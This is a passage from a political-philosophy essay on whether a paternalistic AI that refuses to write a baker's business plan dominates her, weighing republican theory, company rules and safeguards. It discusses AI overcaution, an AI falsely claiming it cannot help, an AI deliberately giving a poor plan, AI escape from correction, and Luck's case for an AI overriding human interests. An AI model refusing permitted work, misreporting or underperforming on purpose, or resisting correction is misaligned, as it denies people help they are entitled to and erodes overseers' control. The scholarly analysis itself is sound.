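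People also expect someone who wrongs them to make amends. The AI in the bakery case has no money to compensate Ines and no job to lose. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* notes that an AI might have something at stake if we count interests that depend on its goals, such as an interest in continuing to exist or in having electricity. But even if a penalty deters an AI, that does not show that the AI accepts the penalty as deserved.

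An AI could therefore dominate Ines without being able to wrong her. Lazar (2024) holds in *Automatic Authorities* that a system can exercise power over people without being a moral agent, let alone conscious. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a related problem the responsibility gap. When a machine learns to do something its makers could not predict or control, it seems unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine.

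Philosophers could fill the gap by saying that the AI violates Ines's claim even though nobody is to blame, as a sleepwalker might violate someone's claim by wandering into her kitchen. Darwall would find this difficult to accept because he ties obligation closely to accountability. An AI that can never be accountable also seems closer to the falling tree than to the sleepwalker, who can apologise in the morning.

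Republicans have an easier answer, because people can complain of domination even when there is no culprit. Pettit thinks they can then take the complaint to a third party able to remedy the situation, such as the state. He warns against turning every complaint into an accusation, since the job of politics is to understand and rebuild institutions. Ines can ask the company or the state to end the AI's power over her without claiming that either refused her anything. This answers her complaint about power, but it does not give her what she would want from someone who had wronged her, such as an apology.

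### When the makers hold the power

Lazar proposes a test for whether a system or its makers have power over someone. If a system only follows rules written in advance, its makers may be exercising power through it. A system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, can do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. Lazar considers dialogue agents such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users.

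The AI and its makers might also both have power over Ines. Suppose a bank manager decides on loans by his own judgment, and head office could overrule him but never does. A customer is subject to the manager's will and also to head office's, since head office could change his instructions at any time. The company could presumably retrain the AI, so its power over Ines resembles head office's power over the customer. But it might not be able to do so within the four months she has, and until it does, the AI's own judgment decides.

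On Pettit's strict view, the company's managers have power over Ines only if they know they could change how the AI treats people like her. They have never heard of her, but they don't need to have, just as lawmakers don't need to know the name of everyone a law affects. If the managers have not discovered that the AI refuses some requests based on idealized wishes, they have the material means to stop this but not the power to do so. Their ignorance would then make the company less of a dominator. This would be a poor excuse if the company had avoided finding out, because people can be negligent about a power they should have known they had.

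If the makers hold the power, good results alone do not justify their using it. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) accepts that power over others can protect the weak from the strong, but treats it as presumptively in tension with individual freedom, equality between people, and collective self-government. Lazar's standards for justifying such power concern what it is for, how its holder uses it, and who the holder is. Good ends meet only the first standard. The second requires, among other things, that people can understand and contest decisions, and that somebody reviews the conduct of those who decide. The third requires that the holder be entitled to decide within the institution concerned. Where an institution pervades people's lives, that entitlement should come from the people it serves.

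Lazar illustrates authority with the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic. To work properly on most phones, the apps had to use a system designed by Google and Apple, which chose a version that kept data on individual phones and could not support tracing by health workers. Lazar finds it deeply counterintuitive that the companies, and not the health authorities of democratic countries, were entitled to weigh privacy against public health, even if they did so correctly. An AI company that decided how to weigh Ines's informed wishes against her request would be in a similar position, except that Ines herself has the best claim to decide.

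### Whose values the refusal imposes

A refusal can also subject a user to values she does not share. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, give the example of a personal assistant that will not buy meat for its owner because of the norms its makers gave it. They treat this as a question of coercion rather than authority, since the assistant does not order anyone to stop eating meat. In their view, the main coercer, if there is one, is whoever chose the norms. They see the AI as only the means of coercion, as a bank account can be when an abusive partner controls it.

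They do not think every such refusal is coercive. If the owner can easily use another assistant or go to a butcher, she is no more coerced than a shopper whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. That changes if one assistant becomes the standard way to shop. By this reasoning, the refusal does not coerce Ines in variant 5, where equally able helpers are available, but it might in variant 1.

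The bakery case is unusual because the AI acts on a value that Ines holds, or would hold with full information. If she would prize working alone, nobody is imposing that ideal on her. But the AI's refusal also depends on the principle that a person's informed wish should override her actual request, and Ines has not accepted that principle. If the people who trained the AI gave it the principle, they have imposed their view of how her wishes should count.

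Steingrüber and Baum argue that norms of this kind can be illegitimate only because nobody is certain which norms are right. If we were certain, we could justify a demand by showing that it was well founded. The AI's accuracy does not provide this certainty, because it covers only what Ines would want, not whether an informed wish outranks a request. And if Lazar is right about the contact-tracing apps, even certainty about the principle would not make the company the right body to apply it to her.

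Some writers propose that everyone affected by an AI choose its norms democratically. Steingrüber and Baum raise two difficulties: a vote itself rests on norms, such as equality between voters, which somebody might reasonably reject, and what everyone can agree on may be too little to guide an AI. The proposal suits some norms better than others. A self-driving car's speed affects everyone on the road, so people need a common rule. The AI's refusal to help Ines with her bakery mainly affects her, but under majority rule she would have only one vote among millions on it.

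### What the companies' own rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should treat users, and occasionally revise them. Neither company's rules would readily permit the refusal in variant 1. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should generally favor her autonomy. Anthropic also says that unhelpful answers have downsides and are not automatically safe.

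In a passage closer to the bakery case, Anthropic says it matters whether people would endorse their reliance on Claude on reflection. Someone who asks for computer code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in her interest. An AI sure of Ines's idealized wishes might claim to have made such an inference. But together with the passages on autonomy, this passage seems to support teaching her, or asking what she wants, more than refusing her outright.

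OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Under the versions published in 2025, models should normally follow a user's instructions unless those instructions conflict with the developer's or OpenAI's. The company also asks its models not to preach when they refuse, and not to present a deliberately poor answer as their best. The lie in variant 2 would break this last rule. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to be open about declining, so that people can look for help elsewhere.

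Ines can learn what to expect from the published rules, and she would have grounds to complain to the company if a refusal broke them. The company still has its power, because it wrote the rules and can rewrite them.

### The AI's own decision or its makers' rule

Suppose the AI refuses Ines because its makers have given it a rule to withhold help whenever a person's fully informed self would want it withheld, and it correctly predicts that hers would. The table compares this arrangement with two in which the AI decides for itself, on the assumption that refusing her counts as interference.

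| Who decides | Who dominates her | Who might rank above her, on Kolodny's view | Who can answer to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, though its makers could overrule it | The AI and its makers | The people who run the company | The makers, for leaving it to the AI, and perhaps the AI |
| The makers, by a rule that the AI applies | The makers | The people who run the company | The makers |
| The AI, and nobody can overrule it | The AI | Nobody | Perhaps the AI, and otherwise nobody |

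Ines has the same complaint about domination in every row, because she asked for help and someone else decided whether she got it. The rows differ only in whom the complaint is against. Under the rule, the AI is like a licensing clerk with no discretion, and the company that can rewrite the rule has the arbitrary power.

The complaint about paternalism changes somewhat if the makers hold the power. An AI that decides for itself at least knows Ines well, while the makers had never heard of her when they wrote the rule. They decided for everybody that what people would want if informed should override what they ask for. That decision is less personal than an AI's verdict on Ines, but it affects far more people. A rule is also easier to fight, because Ines can quote it, find others it has affected, and ask the company to withdraw it.

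A rule meant to protect Ines could also restrict her. If the makers required the AI to give way whenever a user insisted, the AI in variant 3 would have to hand over the plan, as Ines wants. But the AI in variant 4 could not keep its promise to refuse her, so the makers would have overruled a decision she had made about herself.

When Ines complains to the company, the engineer who trained the AI, the manager who approved the rule and the investors who wanted the product released can each blame the others. Kolodny's theory requires some individual who stands above her, and she may struggle to find one. Pettit's theory does not, because a company that makes decisions and acts on them is itself an agent. Ines can hold the company to account without first working out which of its employees refused her.

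## What could make such a power acceptable

If Ines complains to the company that trained the AI, she could ask for some control over the AI's power to refuse her. The company could instead try to persuade her that the power is acceptable because an AI this accurate and well-meaning will use it well. Republicans want control, but Luck thinks that the right kind of agent might hold such a power acceptably without it.

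### What a safeguard has to do

Suppose a master promises never to whip his slave without a hearing, and keeps the promise for thirty years though he could have withdrawn it at any time. The promise improves the slave's life, but the hearings still depend on his master's will. Likewise, if the AI promised to hear Ines's objections, or to give way when she insisted, but could cancel the promise whenever it liked, she would still depend on its goodwill.

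Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, explains that Pettit requires external checks that take the option of interfering away from someone, change it, or put it "cognitively off the menu". Someone's conviction that it is wrong to interfere with you does not protect you, because he may still come to prefer interfering, through weakness or malice. Pettit has allowed one exception, for an internal obstacle that disables the agent as a phobia does. For example, a man too afraid of heights to use a ladder cannot climb in through your bedroom window, however much he wants to.

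Engineers might give an AI something like a phobia of refusing anyone who insists. That would satisfy Pettit's demand if the AI could not remove the phobia itself. But its makers could remove it, and they would then hold the power. So it matters both what a safeguard changes for Ines and who could take it away.

### Six safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a rule that the AI must help anyone who insists, which turns variant 1 into variant 3. The rule would also fix the problem in variant 6, where Ines is in pain and one request should be enough. It would not help in variant 2, because Ines won't insist on a plan she believes does not exist. It would do harm in variant 4 by overriding her advance instruction.

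The rule can fail even if nobody withdraws it, because someone has to decide what counts as insisting. If the AI decides, it can ask Ines whether she is sure eleven times over three days, each time telling her how proud she will be. Many people would give up, even though the AI had followed the rule. A button would be better because pressing it has the same effect whatever the AI thinks of her reasons.

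Rival helpers turn variant 1 into variant 5. They also help in variant 2, since someone who hears "I can't" from one adviser may well try another, and in variant 6 if the other source of treatment is near enough. The AI can't remove this safeguard alone, because it doesn't control its rivals. But the rivals may behave alike, either because they follow the same principle about informed wishes or because they run on the same model. Suppose three helpers each refuse a tenth of requests. All three will refuse the same request about one time in a thousand if their refusals are independent, but about one time in ten if they share a model.

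In variant 4, the AI already operates under rules that the person sets in advance, and Pettit's example of the locked-up drink shows when such rules give the person control. Simpson explains that this depends on why the friend makes the drinker wait for the key. If the friend does so because those are the drinker's terms, the drinker controls him. If he does so out of annoyance or kindness, he dominates the drinker. An onlooker could not tell these cases apart until the drinker changed the terms. Ines could test the AI in the same way, by changing her rule and seeing whether the AI's conduct changes too.

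A user's rule such as "always give me what I ask for" would fix variants 1 and 6, and "never tell me you can't when you can" would fix variant 2. But most people set no rules, or none that fit the case that comes up. Whoever chooses the default then decides for them, so the AI would have to help even people who had given it no instructions. A vague rule would also let the AI decide what it means.

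A duty to disclose refusals helps only with variant 2, where it only turns a lie into the open refusal of variant 1. It is still worth having, because Ines can't insist, appeal or look elsewhere unless she knows the AI has refused her. Such a duty typically fails by producing a notice that changes nothing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it in sentencing if they received written warnings about its secrecy and limitations. The developer still kept its method secret. Rost thinks the warnings in effect conceded the problem without solving it.

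An appeal to an independent body could repair variants 1 and 6, and variant 2 if the AI also had to disclose its refusals. The appeal would do little if the body could only ask the AI to reconsider. For example, national parliaments in the European Union have eight weeks to object that a proposed law should be left to the member states. If the objections carry a third of the votes, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it may then keep it. In 2012 the Commission withdrew a proposal on the right to strike after twelve parliaments objected, but the reason it gave was a lack of support among the governments.

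Eight weeks would also use up about half of Ines's savings, and nobody should spend that long in severe pain waiting for a hearing. The body would have to ask whether the decision was hers. If it instead asked whether the AI predicted her informed wishes correctly, she would lose every time, because the prediction is correct.

Being able to remove the AI does not directly fix any of the variants. If Ines could have it shut down in variant 1, she would lose the only helper able to save her bakery and still have no plan. The threat of removal does support the other safeguards, since an AI that ignored its button or its appeal body could lose its position. The Romans relied on something similar when they appointed a dictator in an emergency, for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the institution's success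 partly to the dictator's limited advantage over other Romans, who could punish him for staying on. An AI that faced no such pressure would step down only if it chose to.

### Study modes

Some AI products already hold back answers for the user's benefit. Anthropic introduced a learning mode in a version of Claude for universities in April 2025 and offered it to other users later that year. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. Both are meant to respond to a homework question with hints and further questions, so that the student can find the solution. A user chooses the mode from a menu and can leave it in the middle of a conversation. At launch, OpenAI's version gave parents and teachers no way to lock a student into it.

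In the best-known trial of this kind of help, Bastani and colleagues built the tutor themselves (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised maths with no AI, with an ordinary GPT-4 assistant, or with the tutor, a version that gave hints prepared with teachers. The ordinary assistant raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor largely avoided this loss.

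The trial makes it more believable that a fully informed student would want an AI to hold back answers. It can't show how many students would stay in such a mode when the work became hard, because the researchers decided who got which assistant. Nor does it show that anyone may force a student to stay in it. A student who switches the mode off at midnight before a deadline gets her answer, even if her fully informed self would want her to keep trying, whereas Ines in variant 1 would not get hers.

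The study modes therefore combine variants 3 and 4. The student asks the AI to hold back and can end the arrangement without giving a reason. The AI does not need to predict anything about her. The same hints would become withholding at will if the company removed the switch and turned the mode on for everyone its AI judged to be better off learning. The company can make this small change to the product, so students control the mode only as long as the company lets them.

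### Contestation and tough luck

Pettit's model for checking a power of this size is democratic control of the state, which constantly interferes with its citizens by making and enforcing laws. In Pettit's account, citizens limit this power partly by choosing who governs and partly by contestation, in which any person or group can challenge what the authorities do in the courts, the media or the streets.

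No citizen can win every challenge, so Pettit proposes a weaker condition, the tough-luck test. Suppose the state decides to build a prison behind your house. The state passes if citizens share control equally enough that you have good reason to attribute the decision to bad luck rather than to officials who are hostile or indifferent to you. It can pass even if an official who dislikes you pushed for the site, as long as the system would have chosen it without him. You may still campaign against the prison.

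This test is for decisions that come out of a system of shared control, so the AI doesn't pass it just by bearing Ines no ill will and refusing anyone else with the same informed wishes. The AI's judgment alone produced the refusal in variant 1, so Ines can't tell herself that she had her say and lost. She could if a legislature had banned AI business plans after open debate and the courts had upheld the ban.

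The prison is a poor comparison for Ines's bakery. A prison has to go somewhere, and all its neighbours must live with it, so the most any of them can reasonably ask for is an equal share in the decision. But Ines can have a plan whether or not Tomas has one. Shared control suits questions on which people need a common answer, such as whether AIs must disclose their refusals or what an appeal body may order.

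### Whether the checkers dominate in turn

Simpson argues that shared control can't free anyone, because people strong enough to check a power are also strong enough to dominate. He imagines three masters and a slave. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can do it together. Suppose one master wants to attack the slave and the other two are kind. If either kind master changed his mind and joined the attacker, they could overpower the slave, so he is plainly at the masters' mercy. Now suppose all three are kind. The slave is safer, but he can still do as he likes only because they jointly allow it, and he would still be wise to stay in their favor. Simpson concludes that the masters dominate him in both cases.

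The masters stand for one's fellow citizens. If citizens can act together to restrain a government, they can also act together against any one of them. If they can't act together, nobody restrains the government. Simpson thinks nobody can be free in Pettit's sense in either case.

A republican could answer that people who have formed no common plan have no joint power. But nobody can make a revolution alone, so this would mean that citizens who have not yet planned one have no power over the state either. Simpson also gives the example of holidaymakers who could form a human chain to reach a swimmer in trouble. They seem to have the power to rescue him even before they join hands.

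In the 2026 draft, Pettit replies with his distinction between bodies that make plans, like a local council, and teams that follow set plans, like lifesavers on a beach. He regards the people as a team. Their constitution gives them plans for voting a government out, taking it to court and marching against it, but none for attacking a particular citizen. They might acquire such a plan, but she should worry about this only in proportion to how likely it is. Kolodny objects that they would not need a plan of attack, since they could stop restraining the state and let it attack her for them. Pettit answers that a plan for restraining the state does not include a plan for ceasing to restrain it. Citizens could stop together only if each expected the others to stop.

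This argument seems fairly convincing for millions of strangers. Simpson's masters are harder to dismiss, because three people who know each other can quickly make a new plan together. An appeal panel can do the same, since it hears Ines's case, forms a view and decides. If it could rule either way on whether she gets help, its five members would replace the AI as her masters.

Being a team doesn't make a checker harmless either, as Pettit's own remark about lifesavers with unlimited powers shows. What the checkers' plans allow them to do to a person seems to matter more. An appeal panel could have the power to order the AI to release help but not to withhold it. The worst it could then do to Ines is leave her where the AI had put her. That would still be bad enough to make the button a better safeguard than the panel, because with the button she has nobody else to persuade.

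Simpson concludes instead that people can't be free without civic virtue and must rely to some extent on one another's good character. A defender of the AI could use this to argue that if everyone depends on somebody's virtue, the AI's is the most reliable available. But Ines is one of the citizens whose virtue matters, so she has a share in what they do together and none in the AI's decision. Simpson would say that such a small share, which depends on the others' willingness to honour it, is not control. That may be right about any single vote, but it doesn't make depending on the citizens equivalent to depending on the AI.

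### Checking an AI that is far more capable than people

All these checks depend on people being able to operate them. Rost argues that theories of government rely on an unstated assumption that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds, which he calls cognitive comparability. To see what happens without it, he imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. A constitution confines it to certain tasks, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. He also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

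Rost judges this arrangement on six counts: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct the AI or shut it down, non-domination, whether it decides only what lower levels of government can't, and whether the system would survive the AI's failure. He finds that it fails four of them because of the gap in ability itself. He thinks better institutions might fix two of the four failures. Independent reviewers could keep the AI within the limits of its task, and several AIs could check one another so that no single failure is catastrophic. He says legitimacy and non-domination need new theory. Nobody has worked out what it would mean to contest the decisions of an agent that far outperforms everyone contesting them.

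Rost denies that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn a superhuman AI, since the same standards give mixed verdicts on existing institutions. He compares the AI with central banks. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation met the target, and appoint someone else. When one check is weak, the others make up for it. But if an AI's overseers can't judge its work for themselves, they can't assess its explanations, its performance or whether it needs replacing, so all the checks weaken together. A formal power to override the AI doesn't help people who can't tell when to use it or can't enforce it.

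Ines has one advantage over these overseers, because she can want the plan without following the AI's reasoning. Insisting, going to a rival and setting a rule in advance depend on what she decides, whether or not the AI is right. Only an appeal that examines the prediction requires somebody to understand it.

She would still have trouble knowing whether she had got what she insisted on. An AI that thought she ought to struggle could respond to the button with a mediocre plan, and a baker might not notice. A benevolent AI might even think this was kind. Inspectors could catch some of it by posing as bakers and comparing the plans they get with those given to Tomas and people like him, but a much more capable AI might recognise them. Other AIs might do the inspecting better, but if they were trained the same way as the AI they inspected, they might share its view of what is good for bakers.

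Rost lists four ways a very capable AI might come to accept correction. It might value being correctable, conclude by its own reasoning that accepting correction is wise, have a design that makes escape impossible, or be too weak to escape. By the republican standard, the first two leave people dependent on the AI's goodwill. Rost argues that a superintelligence would by definition not be too weak to escape, and he finds no proven design that could hold one. The AI in the bakery case need not be a superintelligence, so a button that it can't disable looks achievable for Ines, although it might not be for her grandchildren.

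### Luck's case for optimal freedom

Luck agrees with Sparrow that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people who couldn't control it, but asks whether that would be so bad. He tests this by putting God in the AI's place. The argument is then that we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. Since God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could prevent it, we should want there to be no God. Luck assumes only that God has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI, and leaves open whether God ever intervenes.

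Anyone who would like God to exist but objects to the AI needs a relevant difference between them, and Luck goes through Sparrow's reasons without finding one. God's goodness does not prevent domination, any more than the AI's does. God might consult people before acting, but they could not overthrow God if they disagreed, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. Sparrow's doubt about whether an AI with a fixed will is an agent does not distinguish it from God either. Luck therefore suggests giving up the premise that we should want to be completely free.

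The parallel with God will not persuade everybody. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has written that he hopes there is no God, and a republican could consistently hope the same. People who do want God to exist may want justice or a life after death, and accept God's power over them for the sake of these. If so, the parallel shows that domination can be worth accepting, but it would still be a drawback.

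Luck's other argument compares two futures. In both, people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves, sink into decadence, and decide to protect their luxuries by striking first at any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or will soon have one. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. The future with the dominating AI is clearly better, though it goes against humanity's interests at the time. Luck concludes that we should want an AI that never acts against our interests for the wrong reasons.

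Luck calls the resulting ideal optimal freedom: people should have as much freedom as they can while something remains able to interfere when that is right. The loss of freedom counts against interfering, so the AI should not stop a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, but it should stop one who burns a child with a cigarette. He does not claim that building a superintelligence would be good, and he is not particularly confident that a friendly one would be the right kind of agent.

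In every case where Luck finds interference clearly right, it protects someone else: the aliens, the burned child, or the people whom terrorists or a rogue state would attack. Without the aliens in the story, humanity sinks into decadence and harms only itself, and the AI takes people's luxuries away because it knows what they would want if fully informed. Some readers would still prefer that future, but it is no longer clearly better. Ines's case is similar. Her decision mainly affects her staff and customers, apart from herself, and they would probably welcome the plan, so if third parties matter here, their interests count against the refusal.

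The ideal of optimal freedom does not settle Ines's case either. It lets an AI interfere when interfering is right, and the dispute is over whether refusing her is right. Luck says people should accept whatever paternalism is warranted, but he does not work out how much that is. He also calls for as much freedom as possible, which seems to favour giving her the plan, since nobody else would lose freedom by it.

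Even someone persuaded by the two futures could want to keep these powers separate. The police may stop a man from attacking his neighbour without having any say in what he eats. Similarly, an AI that needed the power to prevent a war would not also need the power to withhold business advice from bakers.

### Children and competent adults

Luck also appeals to parenting, where most people accept some domination. Gheaus (2020), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, argues that republicans can't eliminate it. Parents share their children's lives closely and continuously, so they will always have some power to act against a child's interests with impunity. In a sentence Luck quotes, Gheaus says that removing this power would sacrifice more important goods, including adequate care and intimacy. Republicans should therefore aim for as little domination as good care allows.

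Gheaus judges parents' power by whether it tracks the child's interests. Accounts of arbitrary power that rely on agreed procedures, or on control by those subject to the power, don't suit children, because children lack the moral authority to do either. Gheaus adds that an adult can accept or decline what other people owe her but a child can't, so those who bring up a child exercise power over her even when they only give her what she is due. She thinks the standard of tracking interests also suits people whose autonomy is compromised by mental illness.

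Her reason for using this standard is also a reason not to use it for Ines. Ines can decline the plan, and can decline to struggle without it. The AI tracks Ines's idealized wishes perfectly, but only someone who lacked the authority to decide would have to be content with that. Luck notes that people might resemble children beside a superintelligence, but says he is not arguing from this that they are too immature to govern themselves.

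The AI in variant 1 would be hard to defend even if Ines were a child. Gheaus denies that parents have a right to stop others from benefiting their child, and strongly objects to any monopoly of power over children. She proposes compulsory early day care and a kind of secular godparent for every child, so that each has lasting ties to adults outside the home. By her standard, an AI that was a child's only source of help would have too much power over the child, however well it understood them.

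Gheaus also thinks republicans should accept some loss to a child's other interests if this makes her upbringing less dominating. If that trade is right for a child, it is hard to see why a competent adult should give up control over her own affairs for a somewhat better result. Gheaus does not regard the remaining domination as harmless, either. In a comment under Justice Everywhere's *Having slaves and raising children*, she suspects that republicans have to struggle more than liberals to accept any form of child-rearing as entirely unobjectionable.

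The remaining power of parents is excusable largely because nobody could supervise it closely without spoiling the intimacy that children need. That excuse does not cover an AI's power to refuse a baker, because an outside body could read its refusals without damaging anything comparable, provided that Ines and the others agreed to let strangers see what they had told it.
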